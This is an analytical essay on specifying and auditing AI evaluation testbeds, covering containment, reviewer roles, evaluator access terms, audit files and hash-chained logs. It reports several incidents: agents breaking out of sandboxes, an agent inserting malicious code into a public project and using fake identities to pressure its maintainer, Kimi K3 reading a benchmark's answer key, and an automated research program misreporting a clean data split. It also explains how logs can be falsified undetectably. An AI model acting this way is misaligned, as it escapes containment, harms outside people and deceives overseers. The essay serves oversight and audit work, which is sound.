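Suppose the gateway's software has an unknown flaw. An auditor who checks the configuration will find the route and the rules in place and correctly report that the testbed conforms. The same check would give the same result after a break-out, provided the agent had changed nothing. Under the property, which rules out any run in which data reaches another address, the testbed was nonconforming even before the break-out, because the flaw had always made such a run possible.

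If the constraint is the configuration, the specification permits every run that a correctly configured testbed could produce, including the break-out. B ⊆ P then holds, and the fault is that P ⊆ G does not. If the constraint is the property instead, the specification forbids the break-out, so B ⊆ P is false.

A negative test would reveal the flaw only if it happened to exploit it, so writing the constraint as a property doesn't make the flaw easier to find in advance. An auditor can confirm the gateway's initial rules by reading them, but the invariance argument for the network constraint also requires that nothing inside the sandbox can get around those rules. Whether that holds depends on the quality of the gateway's software and on the agent's skill.

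This dependence is particularly awkward when the experiment measures hacking ability. The evaluator is testing whether the model can discover unknown flaws, but the containment works only if the model can't discover one in the gateway. That assumption may also become false when a new model is tested, even if the testbed hasn't changed. Irregular says that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but that this may stop being true as models become stronger.

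A sensible specification states the property, the configuration and the assumption connecting them. The auditor can then check the configuration, while a methodological reviewer asks whether the assumption is reasonable for the model under test. If the gateway fails anyway, the property makes clear that a breach has occurred. The property also gives the operators a reason to add a barrier or monitor that doesn't share the gateway's software, so that one flaw is less likely to defeat both.

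In an October investigation of an incident in its own evaluations, AISI (2026) wrote that environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected". This is a demanding property, and an auditor could not check it until someone had defined the harms and listed the barriers meant to prevent them.

### A specification that permits too much

The AISI incident took place in July, during a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the intended scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two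 in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the Mythos 5 actions in nine of that model's 43 runs.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour.

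A conformance review would not have prevented this, because the open internet connection, the disabled filters, and the sandbox separating the agents from AISI's other systems all matched the specification. No agent tried to break out of that sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this environment, where the evaluators had granted the access on purpose, from Irregular's, which was misconfigured. A reviewer who tried to open an outside website would have discovered Irregular's mistake, but at AISI the same test would only have confirmed that the environment matched the specification.

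A methodological reviewer could have asked why the agents needed the internet and whether they had more access than that purpose required. AISI wanted them to download tools, but an open connection also let them create accounts, upload files and message strangers. According to OpenAI, the task prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet.

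That omission would make some of the actions hard for an auditor to classify. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside network services and exposed a server in its environment to the internet. AISI considered these actions unsanctioned because they involved real services outside the simulated network and weren't needed for the task. But a list of networks that an agent may attack doesn't establish whether it may open an account elsewhere. Adding a rule to the prompt would make the auditor's decision easier, but it wouldn't stop a model that ignored the rule.

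Internet access also weakened the comparison between runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, inviting other agents to collaborate on the challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that an agent from another lab had left in public view. Comparing the runs' starting hashes would not have revealed this influence, because it passed through GitHub.

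The incident also involved an ordinary nonconformity. In several runs, AISI had misconfigured the task prompt, so the agent wrongly believed that it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding the intended scope. A reviewer could have found this by comparing the prompts with the design. Correcting the prompts would probably have helped, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

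AISI says it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A reviewer who approves such a permission should therefore record which models the approval covers. AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI tightened its access controls, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed how it designs evaluations. AISI was then able to resume most of its evaluation work.

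If an evaluator removes internet access altogether, a model that could find a tool online during a real attack may fail the exercise, and the evaluator may then underestimate the danger. AISI and Irregular both give realism as a reason for allowing access. It is a good reason, but it justifies only the kinds of access the exercise needs. Downloading a tool, for example, doesn't require the ability to message a software maintainer.

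### A constraint that is too loose

Evaluators can limit access with an allowlist, a list of approved destinations, as *FDE-Bench* does for package registries. An allowlist can still permit too much, as appears to have happened in a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to ComplexDiscovery, the US testing firm Frontier Security ran the model on benchmark software from AISI. The model copied the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answer key instead of solving the task. On 8 August, Frontier clarified that the sandbox had blocked most of the web, but an allowlist intended for package maintenance had left GitHub reachable.

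On this account, the network satisfied its constraint, and an auditor who compared the network log with the list would have found no breach. The list was meant to support software installation, but GitHub hosts both software packages and the benchmark, so a rule that approves the whole site allows access to both.

A broader conformance review could have caught the problem only if the specification also said that the agent could not read the reference answers. An auditor could then have found the violation before the test by trying to download the benchmark from inside the sandbox. Checking file permissions would not have been enough, because the answers were on an outside site. If the specification relied on the allowlist alone to protect the answers, an auditor would have had nothing to report, and a methodological reviewer would have had to notice the missing constraint.

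Reviewers need to check for the two kinds of specification fault differently. At AISI, a reviewer needed to notice that no constraint limited what agents could do online. At Frontier, someone had already written an allowlist, so the reviewer needed to look for unwanted material that it still let through. The second fault may be easier to overlook, since an allowlist suggests that somebody has dealt with the risk.

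Frontier could have replaced access to GitHub with a local store of approved packages. This would be safer, but an agent might fail a task because the store lacked a package it needed, and the score would understate its ability. The evaluator could reduce that risk by working through each task in advance and adding the packages that a legitimate solution requires.

Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the model lacked guardrails that would have stopped the behaviour. Even if he is right, an evaluator shouldn't rely on such guardrails to protect the answers. A model that copied the answers could score higher than a more capable model that declined to copy them and had to solve the task.

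## Who reviews a testbed, and what they are allowed to see

Reviewers needed to test the live environment to check for a problem like Irregular's open connection, and to review the plan to assess a decision like AISI's to grant internet access. These two jobs are done at different points in an experiment.

### Four roles

| Role | When | Question | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | During construction | Does the testbed work as I meant it to? | Everything |
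| Methodological reviewer | Before the first run | Can this design support the conclusion? | The specification, the tasks and the intended claim |
| Quality-assurance inspector | During the runs | Are the operators following the approved plan? | The plan, the live testbed and the record of changes |
| Auditor | Afterwards | Did each constraint hold? | The specification, complete records and, ideally, the testbed itself |

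In the repair example, the engineer who installs the gateway rules would normally try a forbidden address before anyone else sees the testbed. Builders know the system best and can fix a fault within minutes. But if they misread the specification, they will repeat the mistake in their checks. An engineer who thinks an isolated sandbox is allowed to send name queries won't test whether they are blocked.

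On a small team, one person may have to fill several roles, but no one should audit their own advice. A methodological reviewer who recommended an allowlist, for example, has a reason to overlook what it lets through.

### The inspector: Good Laboratory Practice

Drug-safety laboratories have had inspectors of this kind since 1979, when the US rules on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) took effect. The rules (21 CFR Part 58) cover the laboratory and animal studies that companies submit to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as evidence that a product is safe. Each study has a written protocol and a study director responsible for it. The laboratory must also have a quality assurance unit, whose members may not help direct or conduct the study they inspect. They can work for the same laboratory, so an AI developer could do the same by having one team's engineers inspect another team's testbed.

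The unit keeps a copy of every protocol and a master schedule of all the laboratory's studies. It inspects each study at intervals, signs a record of each inspection, and immediately tells the study director and management about any problem likely to affect the study's integrity. It checks that nobody departed from the protocol without authorisation and documentation. When the study ends, the unit compares the final report with the raw data and signs a statement listing the dates when it inspected the study and reported its findings.

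Much of this carries over to a testbed. A master schedule of evaluations would make it harder for a developer to drop one whose result was embarrassing. GLP also requires the laboratory to establish the identity and composition of each batch of the substance under test. This corresponds to constraint 5 in the repair example, which requires the model to be the version the report names. But an evaluator who reaches a model through an API can't examine it as a chemist can analyse a sample of the batch, and has to rely on what the provider says.

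Other parts of GLP fit testbeds badly. An inspector who watches technicians dose animals for a morning learns something about the rest of the study, because the same people repeat the same procedure for months. In a testbed, 100 agents may work at once, each taking hundreds of steps that nobody planned, so software has to do much of the monitoring and somebody has to check the software. GLP also calls for a signed amendment for every change to the protocol. AI engineers may alter a scaffold several times a day, so it would be more practical to require an amendment only when a change could affect a constraint.

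The unit also doesn't judge whether the protocol was good. Under GLP, the FDA can inspect laboratories and disqualify those that break the rules. Most AI evaluations have no equivalent regulator.

The FDA can see the quality assurance unit's written procedures and ask management to certify that inspections took place, but Part 58 exempts the unit's findings from the agency's routine inspection of records. This lets the unit's inspectors write frankly to their own management. It also means outsiders know that an inspection took place but not what it found. AI developers have made similar arrangements with some of their outside reviewers.

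### The methodological reviewer: registered reports

In 2013, journals began to offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's design before anyone knows its results. At the first stage, the researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis. Reviewers can still have the design changed, and if they are satisfied, the journal accepts the study in principle. The researchers then collect the data. At the second stage, the reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan and whether the conclusions follow from the data. The journal can't use a dull or unwelcome result as a reason to reject the paper.

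Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis found support in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary publication favours positive results. An AI developer that evaluates its own model has at least as strong an interest in the outcome as a psychologist does.

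The first stage would be a good time to review a specification, because AISI could still have narrowed its agents' internet access then. But the reviewers read a plan rather than a working testbed, so they would have missed Irregular's open connection.

Journal review often takes months, and by then a newer model may be out and the assumptions behind the approved containment may be outdated. Publishing the plan can also spoil the test, because the tasks may end up in a model's training data. An evaluator could instead give the specification to an outside reviewer in confidence and publish only its hash, so that anyone who later sees the document can check that it hasn't changed.

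Safety testers often look for behaviour that nobody predicted, and a fixed list of hypotheses would hamper them. Registered reports reasonably allow unplanned analyses as long as the authors label them. A testbed's constraints can likewise stay fixed even if the list of behaviours to look for remains open.

### Reviewing environments in bulk

People can't review every environment in a collection of tens of thousands. In *POSEIDON*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used public scientific code to build 97,659 environments for training agents in data analysis. A language model, GPT-5.5, checked each candidate and sent faulty ones back for up to three rounds of revision. The researchers then randomly sampled 600 of those that passed, spread across disciplines, task types and levels of difficulty, for people to audit.

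Three auditors reviewed each environment. All had a PhD or equivalent research experience, and at least one knew the discipline. They received the task instruction, the input data, the sandbox, the reference program, the evaluation script and the documented requirements for running it. They didn't see the automatic checker's verdict or explanations, or the history of revisions, and they saw the reference answer only if a check on execution required it. An auditor who knew that an environment had already passed might examine it less carefully.

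The auditors applied seven criteria:

1. The task addresses a meaningful scientific problem.
2. The instructions are specific enough to determine a valid answer.
3. The computation is scientifically sound.
4. The reference program carries out that computation.
5. The data, program, answer and evaluation script are consistent with one another.
6. The program runs in the sandbox and reproduces its output.
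7. The evaluation script accepts the reference answer and rejects wrong ones.

They marked each criterion "pass", "fail" or "uncertain", gave a short reason, and did not count "uncertain" as a pass. A separate procedure ran the reference program twice and gave the evaluation script at least two wrong answers. Of the 600 environments, 573 (95.5%) met every criterion. The other 27 failed at least one or could not be verified, and at that rate the whole collection would contain about 4,400 such environments.

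Zhang and colleagues describe the acceptance rule in two ways. In the main text, an environment passes only if all three auditors approve it. In the appendix, the auditors record independent decisions, then discuss their disagreements, and a senior auditor settles any that remain, so an environment could pass after one auditor initially rejected it. The 95.5% figure describes the final outcome, not how often the three auditors agreed before discussion. Readers would need that initial agreement rate to judge how much a verdict depends on who gives it.

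The seven criteria mix the methodological reviewer's question with the auditor's, and none of them concerns containment. An environment could meet them all with an open network connection, or with the reference answer in a file that the agent can read. Zhang and colleagues disabled external network access when they ran agents, but the audit criteria did not cover that setting.

Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, also used a language model as the auditor. Their system turns ordinary software, such as a radiology viewer or an accounting package, into environments where agents practise using a computer. One agent installs and configures the software, but it often stopped too early, filled the software with placeholder data, left it on a set-up screen, or claimed to have checked things it hadn't.

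The researchers therefore designed the review assuming that the building agent's claims are unreliable. The building agent must produce evidence, including screenshots and execution logs, and a separate audit agent checks it against a quality checklist and lists any problems. For example, a screenshot of a crash screen shows that the environment is broken, even if the building agent claims it works.

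This is a sound principle for human auditors too, but the design has two weak points. The builder produces the evidence, so the auditor may never see a fault that the builder didn't capture. For example, a screenshot of a working radiology viewer doesn't show whether a network connection is open. Both agents also run on the same models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with different tools and instructions. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of fault, it may do so in both roles. Letting the auditor open the environment and run their own tests avoids the first problem, and using a different model or a person as the auditor reduces the second.

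### What "independent" covers

A reviewer can be independent in one respect and not in another. Even when reviewers work for an outside organisation, readers should ask who pays for the work, who sets its scope, who picks the material to examine and who may publish the findings.

METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided model access and tokens for it. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Developers therefore can't pressure METR by withholding a fee, but they can refuse it access to their next model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements and rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company. This removes one motive for leniency, but evaluators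 still need the company to give them access.

A competent reviewer can miss a fault that lies outside the audit's scope. Suppose the audit contract for the repair testbed covers "the agent's sandbox". The auditor could test every connection from the sandbox and never look at the scorer's machine, where the reference answers might be accessible from the internet.

The choice of sample can also hide an incident, even when everybody acts in good faith. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed the January case, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. If METR had received only the incidents from the first search, it would have investigated three and had no reason to suspect a fourth. An auditor should ask for the complete list of runs and draw the sample from that.

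### The terms that METR and Redwood accepted

When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of an internal review by an Anthropic team, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. This access is enough to judge whether an argument is coherent, but it is a weak basis for checking a testbed because the developer supplies the facts.

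In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint exercise. It involved more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier engagements, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept the devices it issued on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose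 what it had removed. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

METR's investigation of the break-ins by Claude has broader terms. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but the agreement as described doesn't let METR extend the work on its own.

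On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was embedding a METR team in the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it conceals. This right to challenge redactions is a large improvement on the OpenAI pilot, because readers can at least learn that something contested is missing.

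Anthropic does not give every evaluator these terms. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and have publication rights similar to METR's. A reader would need to know the reviewer's tier to interpret a claim that an Anthropic evaluation had "independent review."

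OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the terms differ between assessors and that OpenAI often approves the members of each team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good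 Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

The AI Assurance Levels, a four-level scale proposed in 2026, offer a way to compare such arrangements. The scale grades audits of a whole developer, including its security and internal use of AI, by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 covers time-limited audits of particular systems, and level 4 requires continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the developer. Its proposers recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Higher levels require more access, because an auditor can't rule out deception by reading only what the developer has selected. Two researchers spending three weeks on one monitoring system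 would be near the bottom of the scale. A resident team could reach a higher level if it can obtain the original records and doesn't depend on its hosts' account of them.

### Deep access and its costs

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can examine that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. The company compares this with banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because the bank knows its own risks better than any outsider could.

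A testbed auditor who has only the specification and the transcripts can't try a forbidden connection or inspect the gateway's rules, so they can't confirm constraints that require an action to be impossible. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that external evaluators often have limited time, information and access to models, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. They add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

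Secrecy is the most obvious drawback. An evaluator may need information that a company regards as valuable intellectual property to assess a risk, and a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that this leads to disputes and redactions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share such details after internal approval when there is a strong enough reason. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, which protects the company's secrets but also keeps the team from asking those colleagues to check its reasoning.

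The conflict between secrecy and access is usually limited in testbed audits, because an auditor can check a network constraint, a clean start or a token count without learning anything about the model's architecture. Secrecy matters more when a constraint concerns the model itself.

Capture, in which reviewers come to serve the interests of those they review, is harder to rule out. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Reviewers who share an office with the staff may also adopt their assumptions. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that redactions and limits on access be disclosed. Those measures would let readers see some of the pressure on a reviewer, but developers would still pick the reviewer. The bank comparison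 is weakest here because a bank can't choose its regulator.

There are also very few reviewers. Between 20 October and 5 November 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the results of the OpenAI pilot. If one organisation reviews several leading developers, its blind spots will affect every review. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and he expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. They relied heavily on AI agents to get through the material, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

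Krell's objection is convincing for an audit of a whole company. For a single testbed, how convincing it is depends on the number of runs and how much of the checking a program can do. With a program, two people could check the network, clean start and token constraints across the 100 runs of the repair example, but they couldn't read every transcript in a collection the size of Anthropic's.

### A public authority as reviewer

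The EU's AI Act provides for a public authority to review an experiment against a written plan. Article 57 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires each member state to provide at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. A sandbox here is a supervised programme for developing and testing a system before it goes on the market, not an isolated computer. The 2024 text set a deadline of 2 August 2026, though the EU has since changed parts of the Act's timetable.

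The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. The authority supervises the work and can suspend it if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce. Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results, which becomes public only if both sides agree. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines for infringements of the Act, although it remains liable for harm to others. This protection from fines gives companies a direct reason to meet their specification. The authority is in an awkward position because it helps shape the plan and then reports on the result.

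Article 60 covers tests in real-world conditions outside these sandboxes, for certain high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or education. The company submits a plan describing the test's objectives, methods, people, places, period and monitoring. The company generally needs the participants' informed consent. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for the same length. The authority can make unannounced inspections. Under Article 76, it can also suspend or end a test, or require changes, if a serious incident occurs or the company breaks the conditions.

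Few of the testbeds discussed so far would need such a plan, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An exercise designed to stay inside a simulated network doesn't obviously count as real-world testing, even if a misconfiguration later connects it to the internet.

The procedure includes review before, during and after the experiment by a body that the company doesn't pay or choose. Its main weakness is in the first review, because a real-world testing plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, unless national law doesn't allow tacit approval. A company can therefore begin testing under an approved plan that no official has read, so anyone who relies on the approval should ask whether the authority replied.

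## The records a reviewer needs

An auditor can do little with access to a testbed if the operators kept no record of what ran in it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists what people have to settle before anyone can check their claim about an agent: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would decide the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In a testbed, the specification replaces the policy, and the records go into an audit file.

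### The audit file

The specification describes the testbed as written. The machines and settings that the engineers install are the testbed as built, and what happens on those machines during the experiment is the testbed as run. In Irregular's exercises, a record of the testbed as written would not have shown the open connection or the break-ins.

| Item | Testbed covered | What it shows | What it leaves open |
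|---|---|---|---|
| Dated specification | As written | Which constraints applied on which date | Whether anyone built the testbed that way |
| Linking table | All three | Which check and record support the finding on each constraint | Anything the cited records miss |
| Configuration manifest | As built | Versions of the sandbox, scaffold and scorer, the gateway rules, and the model requested | Later changes and omitted settings |
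| Run and network logs | As run | Start and end times, starting hashes, token counts and connections | Events that bypassed the logger |
| Transcripts | As run | The model's messages, tool calls and results | What other programs did after the agent started them |
| Approvals | As written and as built | Who accepted which version, when, and for which models | Whether the approver understood it |
| Log of changes and deviations | As built and as run | Known departures, with reasons and effects | Departures that nobody noticed |

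The operators should generate the configuration manifest from the live machines, because a manifest copied from the design only repeats what the specification requires. Zhao points out that even an accurate manifest shows only what an agent could do, not what it did in a run.

An approval record needs to identify exactly what was approved. In an example Zhao constructed, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its policy requires a separate server to hold an approval naming the recipient and the hash of the attachment. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged that a user had clicked to confirm, but the server held no matching approval, so the email violated the policy. Similarly, a testbed approval should be a signed entry containing the hashes of the specification and manifest, because an auditor can't tell from the word "approved" in a chat thread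 which version the approver had seen.

Each entry in the log of changes and deviations should give the time, the constraint, the runs affected, the reason, the likely effect on the result and the name of the person who accepted it. It should also record whether that person had already seen the scores, because someone who has seen them may be tempted to excuse a deviation if the run went well and repeat the run if it went badly.

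### The linking table

The table below shows how two of the six constraints in the repair example might look after an audit, using Zhao's verdicts. "Contradicted" means that the records establish a violation, and "supported" means that they cover everything in scope and show that all of it conformed. In any other case the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

| | Constraint 1: network | Constraint 4: token limit |
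|---|---|---|
| Specification | Version 3, dated before run 1 | Version 3, dated before run 1 |
| Condition | Every outbound connection goes to an address on list A | The running total never exceeds 200,000, counting resent text every time |
| Scope | The agent's sandbox, from creation to deletion, in 100 runs | Every model call in 100 runs |
| Check of the testbed as built | Read the live gateway rules and try forbidden addresses. Result: passed | Test whether the scaffold stops at the limit. Result: failed, because it checks the total only after each call |
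| Record of the testbed as run, and its writer | Gateway log, written by the network team's gateway | Usage record, written by the model's provider |
| Decision rule | One forwarded connection to another address contradicts the constraint. Complete logs without one support it | One total above the limit contradicts the constraint. 100 complete totals within it support it |
| Result | Undecidable: the log for run 38 lacks ten minutes | Contradicted: run 71 used 203,000 tokens |
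| Deviation | D-1: the gateway's disk filled up. Effect on run 38 unknown | D-2: the last call overshot. Effect on the score at most one percentage point |

The auditor should report the gap in run 38's log as a finding separate from the verdict, as Zhao recommends for lost logs.

The specification's author can fill in everything except the results and deviations before the first run. Doing so lets the author discover, before paying for the experiment, that there is no ordinary record to enter for constraint 6, which requires that the model not recognise the test.

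### Fixing the specification before the runs

If the evaluator notices the total for run 71 and raises the limit in the specification to 210,000, an auditor who receives only the latest version will find 100 conforming runs.

Before a trial begins, clinical researchers are supposed to register its outcomes, the measurements they will use to judge the treatment, so that they can't later choose whichever ones look best. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each published report with those in a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, in the registry entry from that time. One researcher extracted the data, another verified it, and a senior academic repeated the extraction.

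The reports correctly presented 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the trialists hadn't declared as new, more than five per trial on average. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that required a correction. Yet all five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a guideline that requires authors to report the outcomes they specified and explain any changes. The researchers sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

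Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correct if the trialists declared the change in their report, because such changes often have good reasons. They didn't judge the trialists' motives, so their figures measure undeclared changes, not dishonesty. The same rule would suit a testbed. An evaluator who finds the token limit too tight can raise it, provided that the old version of the specification is still available, its hash was published before the first run, and the reason for the change is in the log.

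### Safeguards that exist only on paper

A testbed may not follow its specification, even if the specification is dated. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a research program, built from language models, that proposed, ran and interpreted its own experiments. Its original goal was to identify songs by the band Goose from live recordings. Meiklejohn told it to keep training and test data separate. The program divided pairs of recordings at random, so the same performance could appear in one pair during training and in another during testing, but its report showed a clean split.

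He stopped that project and wrote a stricter method for the next one. It prohibited automatically treating the first and last 90 seconds of a track as composed music, and it reserved 25 recordings for a final test. The program's code applied the 90-second rule anyway. It also opened 22 of the 25 reserved recordings during method selection, because only a label in a data file protected them.

Meiklejohn abandoned this project too, but 1,120 measurement files from the two attempts remained in storage outside the main folder. A later project loaded 131 of them. Removing those 131 files changed the affected number only slightly, but the program had no record of where every file had come from. The starting hash that checks constraint 3, the clean start, would also miss leftover files like these.

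This is one person's account of his own project, though an unflattering one. Meiklejohn concludes that the checks have to run inside the automated process. The program should reject a data split whose parts share a performance, keep reserved data locked until someone records its release, attach a source history to every generated file, and stop if the code contradicts the method. Most of this is ordinary programming, although recognising that code contradicts a written method is harder. Each check should also log every run, so that an auditor can tell a check that found nothing from one that somebody had switched off.

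Some faults are found only months later. A commentary in SC Media, prompted by this summer's incidents, proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", a dated record of the environment's version, the network policy in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, and an identifier for the stored evidence. An evaluator that later discovers a faulty configuration can then look up the runs that used it. The commentary adds that contracts should require evaluators to notify every customer whose runs were affected, even if the fault emerged in someone else's test.

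In Irregular's case, a receipt might have wrongly described the exercise as offline. But once someone found the open connection in one version of the environment, reviewers could have used the version numbers on the receipts to identify the other runs to examine.

### What a hash chain can and cannot show

An auditor who receives a log after the runs needs some assurance that nobody has edited it since. The usual method is a hash chain, which *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' runs, traces to work on time-stamping by Haber and Stornetta. Each record receives a hash that depends on the record itself and on the hash before it:

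h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is a hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. A short gateway log might look like this:

- Record 1: "10:02, sandbox created", with h(1) = H(h(0), record 1)
- Record 2: "10:14, data forwarded to an unlisted address", with h(2) = H(h(1), record 2)
- Record 3: "10:40, sandbox deleted", with h(3) = H(h(2), record 3)

If an operator changes "forwarded" to "blocked" in record 2, the auditor recomputes h(2) and finds it doesn't match the stored value. If the operator replaces h(2) as well, h(3) no longer matches. If the operator recomputes both hashes, the altered log passes unless somebody outside the operator's control holds the original h(3). For this reason, *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, lets operators deposit the latest hash in external storage that accepts additions but not changes. The operators in the repair example could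 send the auditor the final hash as soon as each run ended.

A hash chain protects a record only after it is written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the chain's verification.

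Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of the 28 runs that Dai and colleagues made with SWE-agent and GPT-5.5. They also used a language model to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found no framework that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it, and a check with another company's model gave the same result.

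Zhao proves the general point by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent takes two permitted actions and logs both. In the other, it also takes a forbidden action but doesn't log it. The logs are identical, so no method of reading them can establish that the agent complied, even if they have signatures or a hash chain.

The auditor needs a second record, written by something that the writer of the first doesn't control. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the scaffold of what passed between the scaffold and the model, then compared it with the scaffold's own record. An entry found only in the ledger indicates an omission, and one found only in the scaffold's record indicates a fabrication. In a test whose rules they fixed before the runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. With only 84 clean records, the true false-alarm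 rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

In the repair example, the gateway log can serve as the second record of the model's calls. The team that maintains the scaffold shouldn't also control the gateway, or one team would write both records.

### Checking which model ran

For constraint 5, the model's version, the log contains only the name that the API returned. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues show in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) that this name can be unreliable when researchers buy access through unofficial resellers. They found such services in 187 research papers. Of the 24 endpoints they tested, each offering a particular model through a particular reseller, 11 failed an identity check.

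Official providers have less reason to substitute a model, but they can serve a faulty one by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses for weeks before Anthropic noticed. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

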